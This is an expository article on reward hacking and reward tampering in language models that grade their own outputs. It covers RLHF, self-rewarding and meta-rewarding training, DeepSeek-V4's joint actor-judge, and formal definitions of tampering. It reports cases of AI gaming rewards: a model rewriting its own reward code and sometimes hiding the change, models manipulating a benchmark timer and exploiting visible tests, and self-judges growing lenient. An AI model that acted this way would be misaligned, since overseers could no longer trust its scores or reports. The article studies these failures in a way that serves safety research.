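# Reward tampering when a model judges its own outputs

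## Policy, evaluator and reward tampering

In reward tampering, an AI system scores well in training by interfering with whatever produces the score, rather than by doing the work the score is meant to measure. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a number for them (the reward), and adjusts to receive more. Most writing on tampering assumes that the system and the source of its reward are separate. Some language models, however, now grade their own answers and train on the grades, so the same network produces both the answers and the reward.

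### How a language model learns from scores

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. These probabilities depend on the model's weights and its context. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers inside the network, often billions of them. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay fixed while the model answers. The context is the text the model is currently working from, including the instructions, the conversation so far, and whatever it has already written in its reply. Changing the context affects the current answer, while changing the weights can affect every later answer. During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints.

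The first and longest stage of training teaches the network to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large base model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush and then continued with text about executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. A model with further training gave the name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

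Much of that further training uses scores, and each round has roughly three steps. First, the model writes several answers to a prompt, drawing each token at random according to its probabilities so that the answers differ (sampling). Something then gives each answer a number or picks the better of two (scoring). Finally, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable and those of low-scoring answers less probable (updating). The process then repeats with new prompts. Nobody has to write a correct answer for the model to copy, so a mistake in the scoring directly affects what the model learns.

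The policy is the model in its role of producing answers. The evaluator, or judge, is whatever turns an answer into a score or a preference. It can be a person, a program that compares a result with an answer key, or another neural network. Lambert describes program-checked rewards as the newest of the main methods. They suit mathematics and code but are little use for deciding whether a letter of condolence has the right tone.

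### Human feedback and the frozen reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) handles such cases by training a second network to predict which answers people prefer. OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), became the template for much later work. The team hired about 40 contractors to write sample answers, then fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on them. The contractors also ranked sets of four to nine model answers for some 33,000 prompts. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number.

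The number has a definite meaning. Training fits it so that the difference between two answers' rewards gives the log odds that a labeler prefers one to the other:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

When two answers have equal rewards, the reward model gives each a 50 percent chance of winning. When one answer's reward is one point higher, its predicted chance of winning is about 73 percent.

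The team then trained the policy on about 31,000 prompts, using the reward model's output as the reward. Leaving aside an optional extra term, the policy's training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, $\pi_\theta$ the policy with weights $\theta$, and $r_\phi$ the reward model with weights $\phi$. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model before this stage of training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit over-optimization of the reward model, so they already expected optimization to push the policy toward the reward model's mistakes.

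The most important point for tampering is that training updates the policy's weights $\theta$ but not the reward model's weights $\phi$. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) states this as an assumption of the standard objective, in which only the policy term depends on $\theta$ and the reward for a given answer to a given prompt stays fixed. The policy and evaluator are clearly separate in this setup. InstructGPT, for example, used reward models of 6 billion parameters to score policies of up to 175 billion.

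A policy and its reward model have separate weights, but they can share an origin, and the reward model need not stay fixed. The InstructGPT team built its reward model from a fine-tuned language model of the same family as the policy, with the last layer removed. After the copying, updating one did not change the other. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can collect comparisons on the latest policy, train a new reward model and repeat the process. The method in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) updates the reward model and policy in turn throughout training. The policy then has some influence on its judge because it supplies answers for comparison, but the judge's weights change in response to preferences that the policy did not provide.

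Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward network. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that training the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, by raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, still optimizes the RLHF objective. The trained policy then contains an implicit reward, $\beta \log\left(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$, but this reward is based on a fixed set of preferences that people expressed beforehand.

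### Hacking a reward and tampering with it

A reward model is an imperfect proxy for the quality of an answer. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the labelers whose rankings they were trained on about 72 percent of the time, and those of other labelers about 70 percent of the time. This is respectable, since the labelers agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time. But an answer that a labeler ranks highly isn't necessarily a good one.

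Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) distinguish observed reward from intended reward in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. The observed reward is the score that the training procedure uses. The intended reward is the score that the same output would get if someone measured the designers' aim correctly. The reward process, which turns an output into an observed reward, consists of the evaluator, the information that reaches it, and any procedure for updating it.

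Reward hacking means getting a high observed reward without a matching intended reward, by any route. One route is exploitation, in which an unchanged evaluator wrongly approves of an output. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) retells a well-known case, in which a program learned to play a boat-racing video game. The designers wanted it to finish the race, but the points came from checkpoints along the course, and the program found that it could collect more points by circling forever. The scoring worked as the designers had built it, but they had chosen the wrong thing to count.

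Language models do the same with reward models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), a paper on reproducing such failures in small text-based environments, describes policies that reach high reward while producing incoherent or undesirable text. It adds that researchers have found similar behavior under DPO and related methods. Removing the separate reward model therefore does not remove the problem.

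Everitt and colleagues use "reward tampering" only for improper influence on the reward process itself, and they explicitly exclude merely gaming a reward function. Anthropic compares it to an employee breaking into the payroll system and adding a zero to their salary.

In the best-known demonstration in a language model, from 2024, Anthropic's researchers trained a model in a series of environments that each offered some way to cheat, beginning with flattering a user about politics and progressing to falsifying checklists. They then gave it access to a version of its own code, including the part that set its reward. They had never trained it to change that code, but it did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also tried to hide the change. A comparison model that had not been trained in these environments never tried to change the code in 100,000 trials. The result showed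 that such behavior could arise, but gave little idea of how often it would in ordinary use, because the setup was artificial and the researchers had told the model that it was in training.

Later reports come from less contrived settings. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) relays findings by METR, an organization that tests frontier models, that models exploited visible test cases, used cached answers and manipulated the timer that measured their performance. Writing code that passes only the visible tests is exploitation, but altering the timer looks much more like tampering, because the timer supplies part of the evaluator's input. Another survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), sorts cases by what the policy exploits. It groups reward tampering with rewriting tests, as attacks on the environment, and puts exploiting a judge's blind spots in a separate class. This classification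 is sensible as long as the policy can be distinguished from the judge.

### Inside or outside the agent

The standard reinforcement learning textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, draws the line between agent and environment by convention. In its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the agent makes the decisions and the environment is everything else. Anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily counts as part of the environment. By this rule, a robot's motors and sensors usually fall outside the agent, although they sit inside the robot's casing.

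Sutton and Barto always place the computation of reward outside the agent because it "defines the task facing the agent" and so must be beyond the agent's power to change at will. An agent that could set its own reward directly could choose the largest number available and would have nothing left to learn. But an agent may know exactly how its reward is computed and still find the task hard, just as a person can understand how a Rubik's cube works and fail to solve it. A model can therefore read its grading rubric without crossing the boundary between agent and environment.

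The "must" in that reason is a requirement for the system's designers to meet, and a given machine may still be able to violate it. When Anthropic's model rewrote its reward code, it could reach code that the designers had planned to keep outside the agent, and this mismatch makes "tampering" an apt word for what it did.

Animals seem at first to break the convention, because food is an object in the world but the signal that makes a rat come back for more arises in the rat's own brain. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, conclude that reward signals always originate within the animal, for example in its dopamine system, and that all rewards are in that sense internal. They call the usual picture, in which a critic in the outside world issues rewards, seriously misleading as an account of animals.

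Barto is an author on both sides of this apparent disagreement, and he reconciles them in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (2012). He explains that the theory's "agent" is only the component of the animal that handles reward-based learning. The critic is another part of the nervous system, so it is inside the animal but outside the agent. Singh, Lewis and colleagues accordingly split the environment into external and internal parts in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, with the reward signal coming from the internal part. The two views therefore treat the body differently but draw the same boundary between the learner and its reward signal.

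Tampering is still possible when the reward is produced inside the agent. One example from Everitt and colleagues is a set of experiments from the 1950s in which researchers put electrodes into the pleasure centers of rats' brains. The rats could press for stimulation, and they kept pressing until they forgot to eat. Although their reward had always been internal, this was still tampering, because the current bypassed the machinery that normally ties the reward signal to food and other useful things.

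That tie comes from evolution, but a simulation by Singh and colleagues shows that the best internal reward can differ from fitness itself. Their agent lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness, which stood in for reproductive success, rose only while it was not hungry. Drinking did not raise fitness directly, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. The team compared 3,240 reward functions, and the best one penalized thirst as well as hunger, outperforming every reward based on hunger alone. That reward was still selected for the fitness it produced, and the agent could not change it during its lifetime.

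Many reinforcement learning systems already have an evaluator inside the learner, which Barto calls an adaptive critic. It learns to predict future reward, and increases in its predictions act as rewards themselves. This is a kind of self-assessment, but it raises little concern because the critic learns from a primary reward signal that it does not produce. If its predictions are too high, the rewards that actually arrive can correct them.

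A language model that trains on its own grades has less to check them against, because the grade is the primary signal rather than a prediction of one. If the same weights write the answer and judge it, $\theta$ and $\phi$ are the same parameters, so every ordinary training step on the answers can also change the judge. Anthropic's model clearly interfered when it rewrote code that its designers had set apart to reward it. It is less clear what counts as interference when the model is its own evaluator.

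## How a model comes to score its own outputs

Developers usually let a model grade itself for practical reasons. Human comparisons are slow and expensive, and *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) estimated that labels from a language model cost less than a tenth as much. A frozen reward model also doesn't improve as the policy trains. Recognizing a good answer is often easier than writing one, a difference called the generation-verification gap. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) used this gap to train a model without human labels or a stronger teacher. People preferred the trained model's creative writing over the base model's in 70.5 percent of comparisons.

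A small model can judge its own outputs. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), a policy with 1.5 billion parameters learned almost as well from its own judgments as from the judgments of models with up to 30 billion, on four benchmarks covering medicine, science and research questions.

"Grading itself" covers several arrangements, which differ in how much the policy and the evaluator have in common. Four degrees of overlap matter for tampering:

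| Overlap | Where the judgment comes from | What training the policy can change |
|---|---|---|
| Same output | The model writes the grade, or the standard behind it, along with the answer | The grade itself, token by token |
| Same context | The model answers, then judges in a continuation of the same text | Everything the judge reads, and the judge |
| Same weights | The current model sees the answer in a fresh prompt and judges it | The answer, and the judge through the shared weights |
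| Same ancestor | A separate model judges, but both descend from one original | Only the answer |

Every judge reads the answer, but a judge in the same context also reads whatever the policy wrote before it, such as its reasoning or a remark about how well the task is going. In the first three arrangements, the policy and judge normally share weights, so a method high in the table tends to have the weaknesses of those below it too. If the two models share only an ancestor, updating the policy doesn't change the judge, though they may still have the same blind spots. InstructGPT's reward model and policy already overlapped this much, since they came from the same model family.

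### AI feedback through a separate reward model

The first well-known method of this kind used a separate final judge. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic aimed to train a harmless assistant without human labels of harmful outputs. They instead wrote 16 short principles, the "constitution", and had language models apply them.

In the first stage, Bai and colleagues had the model criticize its answers in the same context in which it wrote them. They gave a helpful but unguarded model prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. After each answer they appended a request to criticize it in light of a randomly chosen principle, and then a request to rewrite it. They repeated this to get four revisions per prompt and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions. The criticisms influenced the training data but produced no score. They may not have mattered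 much, since Bai and colleagues found that they were often inaccurate or overstated and that large models did about as well when asked for a revision directly.

Scoring began in the second stage. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a feedback model, usually a pretrained one, was given a multiple-choice question about which answer better fit a stated principle. Its probabilities for options A and B became the label. The team trained a preference model on 182,831 of these AI comparisons, which covered harmlessness, and 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness. The rest of training was ordinary RLHF, with the preference model supplying the reward. The feedback model had produced all its labels before the policy's reinforcement learning began, so nothing the policy learned could influence them.

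That separation did not prevent reward hacking. When trained too much, Bai and colleagues' models became overly harsh, or added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile prompts. The policy had learned to use phrases that the preference model overrated.

Bai and colleagues called the approach reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. Lee and colleagues, at Google, then compared it with human feedback. They used a large version of the language model PaLM 2 to label answers from a much smaller one, and trained a separate reward model on the labels. In summarization, human raters preferred the trained model's summaries to those of the starting model 71 percent of the time. The figure for training on human labels was 73 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant.

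The team then used a labeler as small as the policy. Its agreement with human preferences on summaries fell to about 63 percent, from 78 percent with the larger labeler, but raters still preferred the trained policy to its starting point 68 percent of the time. This suggests that a policy can learn from a fairly poor judge, at least at the start.

In a further variant, direct-RLAIF, the labeler scores each answer during reinforcement learning and no reward model stands in between. The labeler assigns a probability to every score from 1 to 10, and the reward is the average weighted by those probabilities:

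$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\, P(i \mid y, x)$$

A judge that puts half its probability on 7 and half on 8 gives a score of 7.5, which the procedure then rescales to lie between −1 and 1. For helpful dialogue, Lee and colleagues used the same checkpoint as both the labeler and the starting policy, and raters preferred the trained policy 66 percent of the time. They describe this as strict self-improvement, but the labeler stayed at the original checkpoint while the policy trained, so the two models had the same weights only until the first update.

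### Self-Rewarding Language Models

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University let the judge change along with the policy. They regarded the frozen reward model as a bottleneck because it could not improve during training. Their method, now the reference point for self-rewarding training, works in rounds.

"Self-Rewarding Language Models" starts with Llama 2, a base model with 70 billion parameters, and two small sets of seed data from Open Assistant, a public collection of human-written conversations. The sets contained 3,200 prompts with good answers and 1,630 examples of judging. To make the judging examples, the researchers used Open Assistant prompts that had several human-ranked answers. A fine-tuned model wrote a justification and score for each answer, and the researchers kept the results whose order matched the human ranking.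 Fine-tuning Llama 2 on both sets produced the first model, M1, which could both answer prompts and judge answers.

Each round after that goes as follows:

1. A separate model, Llama 2-Chat, writes new prompts in the style of the seed data.
2. The current model writes four candidate answers to each prompt.
3. The same model receives each answer in a judging prompt, with a rubric that awards up to five points: one each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It writes a short justification and a score. It does this three times per answer, and the procedure averages the scores.
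4. The highest-scoring answer and the lowest-scoring answer form a pair. If all four tie, the procedure drops the prompt.
5. DPO trains the model to prefer the winner to the loser, which gives the next model.

Suppose the four answers average 3.67, 4.33, 3.00 and 2.33. The second and fourth form the training pair, with the second preferred, and the other two are not used. DPO uses only the order, so a judge that scored every answer one point higher would produce the same pair. The judge has to favor the wrong answer to mislead the training. Inflating every score does harm only when scores get so close to the maximum that good answers start to tie with bad ones.

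Yuan and colleagues trained M2 on 3,964 pairs produced by M1, and M3 on 6,942 pairs produced by M2. They tested all three models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. They also checked how often each model, acting as judge, ranked two answers in the same order as people had.

| Model | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length (characters) |
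|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| M2 | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| M3 | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The middle column is more surprising because the later rounds added no new examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model got better at following instructions in general, including instructions to judge by a rubric. The gain is modest, though, and most of the judge's ability came from the seed data, which had already raised agreement from 65.1 to 78.7 percent. The test also used answers that people had ranked for Open Assistant, whereas in training the judge had to rank the policy's own answers.

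The answer lengths in the last column cast some doubt on the win rates in the first. Answers more than doubled in length, and language models acting as judges tend to favor long answers. GPT-4, which decided the win rates, may have shared this bias with the model's own judging. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed. They also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and found that later models had a growing advantage over the baseline. Tests with an answer key showed no such progress. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 60.3 percent for M1 to 57.7 percent for M3. The training prompts included little mathematics, so this is weak evidence against the method, but it does show that the gains didn't extend to a skill that can be checked against known answers.

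M1 writes and scores all its answers before DPO starts training on the resulting pairs, so training can't change those scores. It affects the judging one round later, when M2 takes over both answering and judging. The rubric, the human seed data and the model that writes the prompts stay the same in every round. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, accordingly places self-rewarding and the methods derived from it between human-based evaluation and rewards that involve no human evaluation.

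Later researchers sometimes borrow the idea but keep the judge fixed. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) includes a comparison method adapted from Yuan and colleagues in which a frozen copy of the base model does all the judging, which makes it a shared-ancestor case on the scale above.

Yuan and colleagues left open whether reward hacking can happen in their framework, and under what circumstances. They trained only three models in a single setting and called their results preliminary.

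### Training the judge as well

Yuan and colleagues trained the model on its answers and let its judging improve as a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a follow-up from Meta and two universities, addresses the concern that the judge may fall behind, so that progress stalls or the policy learns to exploit the judge's errors. It adds a third role, the meta-judge, which the same model also plays.

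The team started from Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and had it write seven answers per prompt and eleven judgments of each answer. For every prompt, they took the answer whose scores varied most, because the judge was least certain about it. The model then compared the judgments of that answer two at a time and picked the more accurate one. The team used these comparisons to calculate a rating for each judgment, much like a chess rating, and trained the model with DPO to prefer the highest-rated judgment to the lowest-rated one. To discourage long answers, they chose the shortest answer among those with nearly the top score as the winner, and the longest among those near the bottom as the loser.

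After four rounds, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval had risen from 22.9 to 39.4 percent. Yuan and colleagues' method with the same length control reached 35.5 percent, so training the judge seems to have helped. But the training also taught the judge to give higher scores. The meta-judge preferred the judgment with the higher score 63 percent of the time at first, and 97.7 percent of the time after one round of training. The average score the judge gave then rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5.

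All the answers scored in that measurement came from the original Llama 3, so the scores rose because the judge had become more lenient. It also started to award scores such as 4.75, although the rubric called for whole points. The researchers note that finer scores can help separate answers of similar quality, but they also report that the crowding of scores near the maximum made the judge worse at telling answers apart. They had stopped training the judge after the second round, and its early improvement in agreement with human rankings didn't last in later rounds.

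Scoring whole answers works particularly badly in mathematics, where one wrong step can spoil a long solution. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o's scores for complete solutions agreed with human judgments 32 percent of the time, while its comparisons of two candidates for a single step agreed 88 percent of the time. So they had their model judge its reasoning one step at a time. For each step, the model writes six candidates, compares them in pairs, and adds the best to the solution. The best and worst candidates form a training pair for DPO.

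With a 72-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 55.9 to 60.6 percent over three rounds, while accuracy under the original self-rewarding method fell from 57.1 to 55.8 percent. The averages are noisy because a single question in the smallest benchmark changes that benchmark's score by more than three points. But the benchmarks have answer keys, so a judge that had only become more lenient would not have raised the scores.

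Zhang and colleagues trained the judge in this experiment on about 4,200 examples, which they selected using two other models, OpenAI's o1 and a reward model for reasoning steps. This training raised the larger model's accuracy as a judge from 73.4 to 95.6 percent. During the self-rewarding rounds, the policy improved by using this judge, whose accuracy stayed between 95.2 and 95.8 percent.

These methods all work in rounds, but a self-judge can also supply rewards during reinforcement learning. *AudioRSI* (2026) describes a model that reasons about sound recordings, with a copy of its weights acting as critic. The critic compares $K$ attempts at the same question in pairs. Each attempt $s^{(k)}$ earns 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, averaged over its rivals:

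$$R_{\text{self-critique}}(s^{(k)}) = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j \neq k} r(s^{(k)}, s^{(j)})$$

In a group of five attempts, one that beats three rivals and ties with the fourth scores 3.5/4, or 0.875. If the critic is consistent, every win for one attempt is a loss for another, so the group's average is always one half. The critic therefore cannot raise all the scores at once, as with Yuan and colleagues' pairs. It can still favor a persuasive attempt over a correct one, so the training adds the self-critique score to a reward for the correct final answer.

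### Two evaluators in one model

A model trained with DPO contains a second evaluator in addition to its written verdicts, the implicit reward that Rafailov and colleagues identified. Anyone with access to the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to an answer can calculate this reward. Researchers can therefore find out which of two answers the model "prefers" either by asking it or by checking which answer training has made relatively more probable.

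The two evaluators need not agree. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, repeated Yuan and colleagues' procedure with Mistral-7B and compared the evaluators after each of three rounds. They disagreed on 49.5, 50.3 and 52.5 percent of newly generated pairs. On the pairs just used for training, disagreement went from 50.0 to 48.3 percent. These rates are all close to the 50 percent expected if each evaluator chose independently at random.

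DPO had just adjusted the implicit reward to fit the labels on the training pairs, which were the previous model's written verdicts. Zhou and colleagues therefore interpreted the disagreement on those pairs as mainly a conflict between the old judge and the new one. Either the new judge had improved and was rejecting wrong labels, or it had not improved and was wrong itself.

The second reading looks more likely for this model. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs where the better answer is known, Mistral-7B's written verdicts were right about 50 percent of the time. A judge at that level will disagree with almost any other evaluator on half the pairs, so the finding doesn't establish that the two evaluators disagree in the same way in large, capable models. It does show that self-rewarding training can run for three rounds without making the two evaluators agree, and that "the model's own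 judgment" is ambiguous until someone specifies how to obtain it.

Zhou and colleagues also found a clearer case of the length problem, in which most of the apparent improvement came from longer answers. With a version of Mistral-7B that already followed instructions well, three rounds of self-rewarding raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 16.1 to 28.4 percent. Adjusted for length, the win rate rose from 23.5 to 26.7 percent in the first round and then fell back to 24.0, while the answers grew from about 1,550 to 2,870 characters.

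Their remedy is to penalize disagreement between the two evaluators and train only on pairs where both agree. This brought the same model's length-adjusted win rate to 35.0 percent. The verdicts on which the evaluators agreed were also right more often on RewardBench. Agreement alone is weak evidence of accuracy, because two evaluators that share weights could easily make the same mistake.

The literature uses "self-reward" for other quantities too. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees for a version in which the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives to its own answer:

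$$r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\theta_t}(y \mid x)$$

Training on this reward makes likely answers even more likely. With this reward, the model writes no verdict and follows no rubric, so the guarantees don't carry over to the judge in Yuan and colleagues' method. Rewards based on a majority vote among the model's answers also involve no written verdict.

### Judgments inside the answer

In Yuan and colleagues' method, the judge at least starts from a fresh prompt. Some more recent methods put the judgment into the text that the policy is already writing. This saves computation and can help the model while it works, because a warning that a plan is failing can be used before the plan has failed.

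*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) has a model plan a passage, write it, and then assess it in a "post-thought" within the same context. When a rule can label the passage as good or bad, training rewards the model if its assessment matches the label, so a model that calls every passage good earns nothing on the bad ones.

In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), a model mixes reasoning steps with criticisms of those steps in a single output. After learning from examples alone, the model judged only 4 percent of its answers to be wrong, when 29 percent were. With a reward for accurate criticisms, it judged 21 percent to be wrong. Using the criticisms themselves as a reward for each reasoning step brought no robust gains.

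Other projects do feed such judgments back as reward. The agents in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) write a short assessment of their progress before each action. The assessment guides the action, and a fixed rule then converts it into a number that is added to the environment's reward. According to the paper, a stronger policy writes more reliable assessments, which in turn strengthen the policy. This benefit depends on the assessments staying accurate, because an agent could also gain reward by learning to write more favorable ones. The environment's reward counteracts this incentive, and the weight on the self-assessments varies during training.

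A model can also write the standard that something else uses to grade its output. In *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), the model writes a rubric and then an answer in one output. Part of its reward depends on how well the answer meets that rubric, and another part on how well it meets a reference rubric that the model did not write. The paper warns that the model may write a few trivial criteria and satisfy them easily.

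Models can write useful rubrics. In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), the model derived grading criteria for medical questions from a reference answer it had put together itself. On two of the three models tested, these criteria worked about as well in training as criteria written by physicians. That rubric came from a separate step, whereas in *Think-with-Rubrics* the policy earns reward for the rubric and the answer together, so it can raise its reward by making the rubric easier as well as by improving the answer.

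### Which frontier models do this

Self-judgment has moved from research papers into the training of large commercial models, and the best-documented examples come from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the model gave itself feedback on open-ended questions by voting among several of its own judgments. As a judge, DeepSeek-V3 scored 87.0 percent on RewardBench, about level with the best versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the time. Voting among six judgments raised its score to 89.6 percent.

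The successor, V4, fully combines the roles of answering and judging. For tasks that a program can't check, the model judges attempts against rubrics, replacing the conventional reward model that outputs a single number. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) states that "the actor network natively functions as the GRM", where GRM stands for generative reward model, a judge that reasons in text before giving its verdict. Reinforcement learning trains the answering and the judging together, with a small set of human annotations.

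Judging and answering overlap more closely here than in Yuan and colleagues' rounds, because DeepSeek trains the judging directly and together with the answering. The company argues that the judge benefits from all of the model's reasoning ability, and it describes the resulting scores as highly robust. DeepSeek does this joint training in specialist models for particular domains, then trains the final V4 to imitate them. Any leniency a specialist developed toward its own work could therefore reach the released model through the answers the specialist had learned to prefer.

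Two models released in 2025, DeepSeekMath-V2 and Kimi K2 (from the Chinese company Moonshot), also judged their own work during training. Other models probably did too. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish technical reports that describe where their rewards come from, while the developers of the leading closed models disclose much less about this part of training.

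## Whether tampering can be defined when the evaluator is the agent

The specialist models behind DeepSeek-V4 answer and judge with the same weights, and so do the later models in Yuan and colleagues' rounds. Deciding whether such a model has tampered with its reward requires a more exact definition than "improper influence on the reward process", which leaves "improper" undefined. Everitt and colleagues spell out what it means, but they had a more ordinary arrangement in mind, typically a reward program running on a computer near the agent, so it takes some work to see how far their definition applies to a model that judges itself.

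### Influence that breaks the designers' conditions

Their model starts with a state $S_t$, which is everything relevant about the situation at time $t$. A reward function with parameters $\Theta_t$ turns the state into the observed reward. The designers' aim corresponds to another setting of those parameters, $\Theta_*$, which gives the intended reward:

$$R_t = R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\qquad R^*_t = R(S_t;\Theta_*)$$

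Both rewards concern the same state, so any difference between them comes from the parameters. $\Theta_*$ is fixed, but $\Theta_t$ has a time index because the designers may correct the reward function in use, or the agent may alter it.

Designers seldom have access to $\Theta_*$. They build an approximate reward function and rely on conditions under which it will match the intended one, or eventually match it after some corrections. Everitt and colleagues call these the intended conditions. An agent tampers with its reward function if it influences the function by causing one of these conditions to fail.

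Tampering requires both halves of that definition. An agent that asks its user a question, prompting the user to correct the reward function, has influenced the function without breaking any condition. If a power cut corrupts the reward program, a condition is broken, but the agent didn't cause it. The definition doesn't require intent, so an agent that stumbles on a way to alter its reward function tampers as much as one that planned to.

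The paper's example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The designers want diamonds in the goal area and no rocks, so the intended reward is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks. The observed reward uses two adjustable parameters:

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t}\cdot(\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t}\cdot(\text{rocks in goal area})$$

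The reward parameters start out reversed, at −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks. A user stands on one square and sets both parameters to their intended values when the agent visits. The parameters sit on two other squares, and each flips between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on it. The agent is not supposed to walk around the user or step on the parameter squares.

With one diamond and one rock to play with, the possibilities look like this:

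| What the agent does | Diamond, rock parameters | Observed reward | Intended reward | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits the user, delivers the diamond | +1, −1 | 1 | 1 | Hold |
| Visits the user, delivers the rock | +1, −1 | −1 | −1 | Hold |
| Avoids the user, delivers the rock | −1, +1 | 1 | −1 | Broken |
| Flips the diamond parameter, delivers both | +1, +1 | 2 | 0 | Broken |

An agent that maximizes observed reward will choose the last of these. Delivering a rock after visiting the user is bad work, but it isn't tampering. The agent that avoids the user tampers by preventing a correction, even though it never touches its reward function.

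The same grid can also illustrate exploitation. Suppose the user mistakenly set both parameters to +1. The agent could then visit the user, collect the rock along with the diamond, and earn 2 while every condition still held. The fault would lie in the reward function the user chose.

An agent can also falsify the input to the reward function without changing the function itself. In a second version of the grid, the reward depends on what the agent can see, and stepping on a special square adds a fake diamond to its view. Everitt and colleagues call this input tampering, which occurs when the agent changes the relationship between the facts that matter for the task and the reward function's input beyond the range the designers meant to allow. An agent with a camera may turn it, for example, but not cover the lens with pictures of diamonds.

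### Why the mathematics alone cannot identify tampering

A standard Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem, consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state, and rewards. Everitt and colleagues point out that nobody can determine from this description whether an agent has tampered with its reward function, which matters a great deal for models that judge their own outputs.

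One can always treat the two parameters in the rocks-and-diamonds grid as part of the state. The reward is then a single fixed function of the enlarged state, and flipping a parameter is a move like any other. The same numbers would describe a game in which flipping a switch to make rocks worth more is a legitimate and good move. Flipping a parameter counts as tampering only because someone has marked two squares as the reward function and decided how the agent should behave around them.

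*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes the same split from the side of the learning algorithm. Suppose an agent can press a button that adds points to its feedback. The algorithm optimizes whatever feedback it receives, so an agent that presses the button all day succeeds by the algorithm's standard but fails by that of the designer, who knows what the feedback was for.

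Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, reach a similar conclusion about people whose preferences an AI system can change. In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but the system can turn him into a conspiracy theorist who always wants to see them. Most readers will side with the original Bob, but a different story with the same mathematics can make the system's influence look welcome. Adding Bob's state of mind to the description of the state doesn't settle this, because someone still has to decide whether the original or the changed Bob's evaluation counts.

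### Putting the policy's weights in place of the reward function

Now let the policy supply its own reward. Write $\theta_t$ for the model's weights, $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for an answer. The model's judgment replaces the separate reward function, so $\Theta_t$ becomes $\theta_t$:

$$y \sim \pi_{\theta_t}(\cdot \mid x) \qquad\qquad R_t = R(x,y;\theta_t)$$

In the simplest training rule, each answer changes the weights as follows:

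$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\, R(x,y;\theta_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ points in the direction that makes the answer more probable. The same step changes the weights that will produce the next score, $R(x,y;\theta_{t+1})$. The rule treats the current score as a constant, so any change in the judge is a side effect of learning to write different answers.

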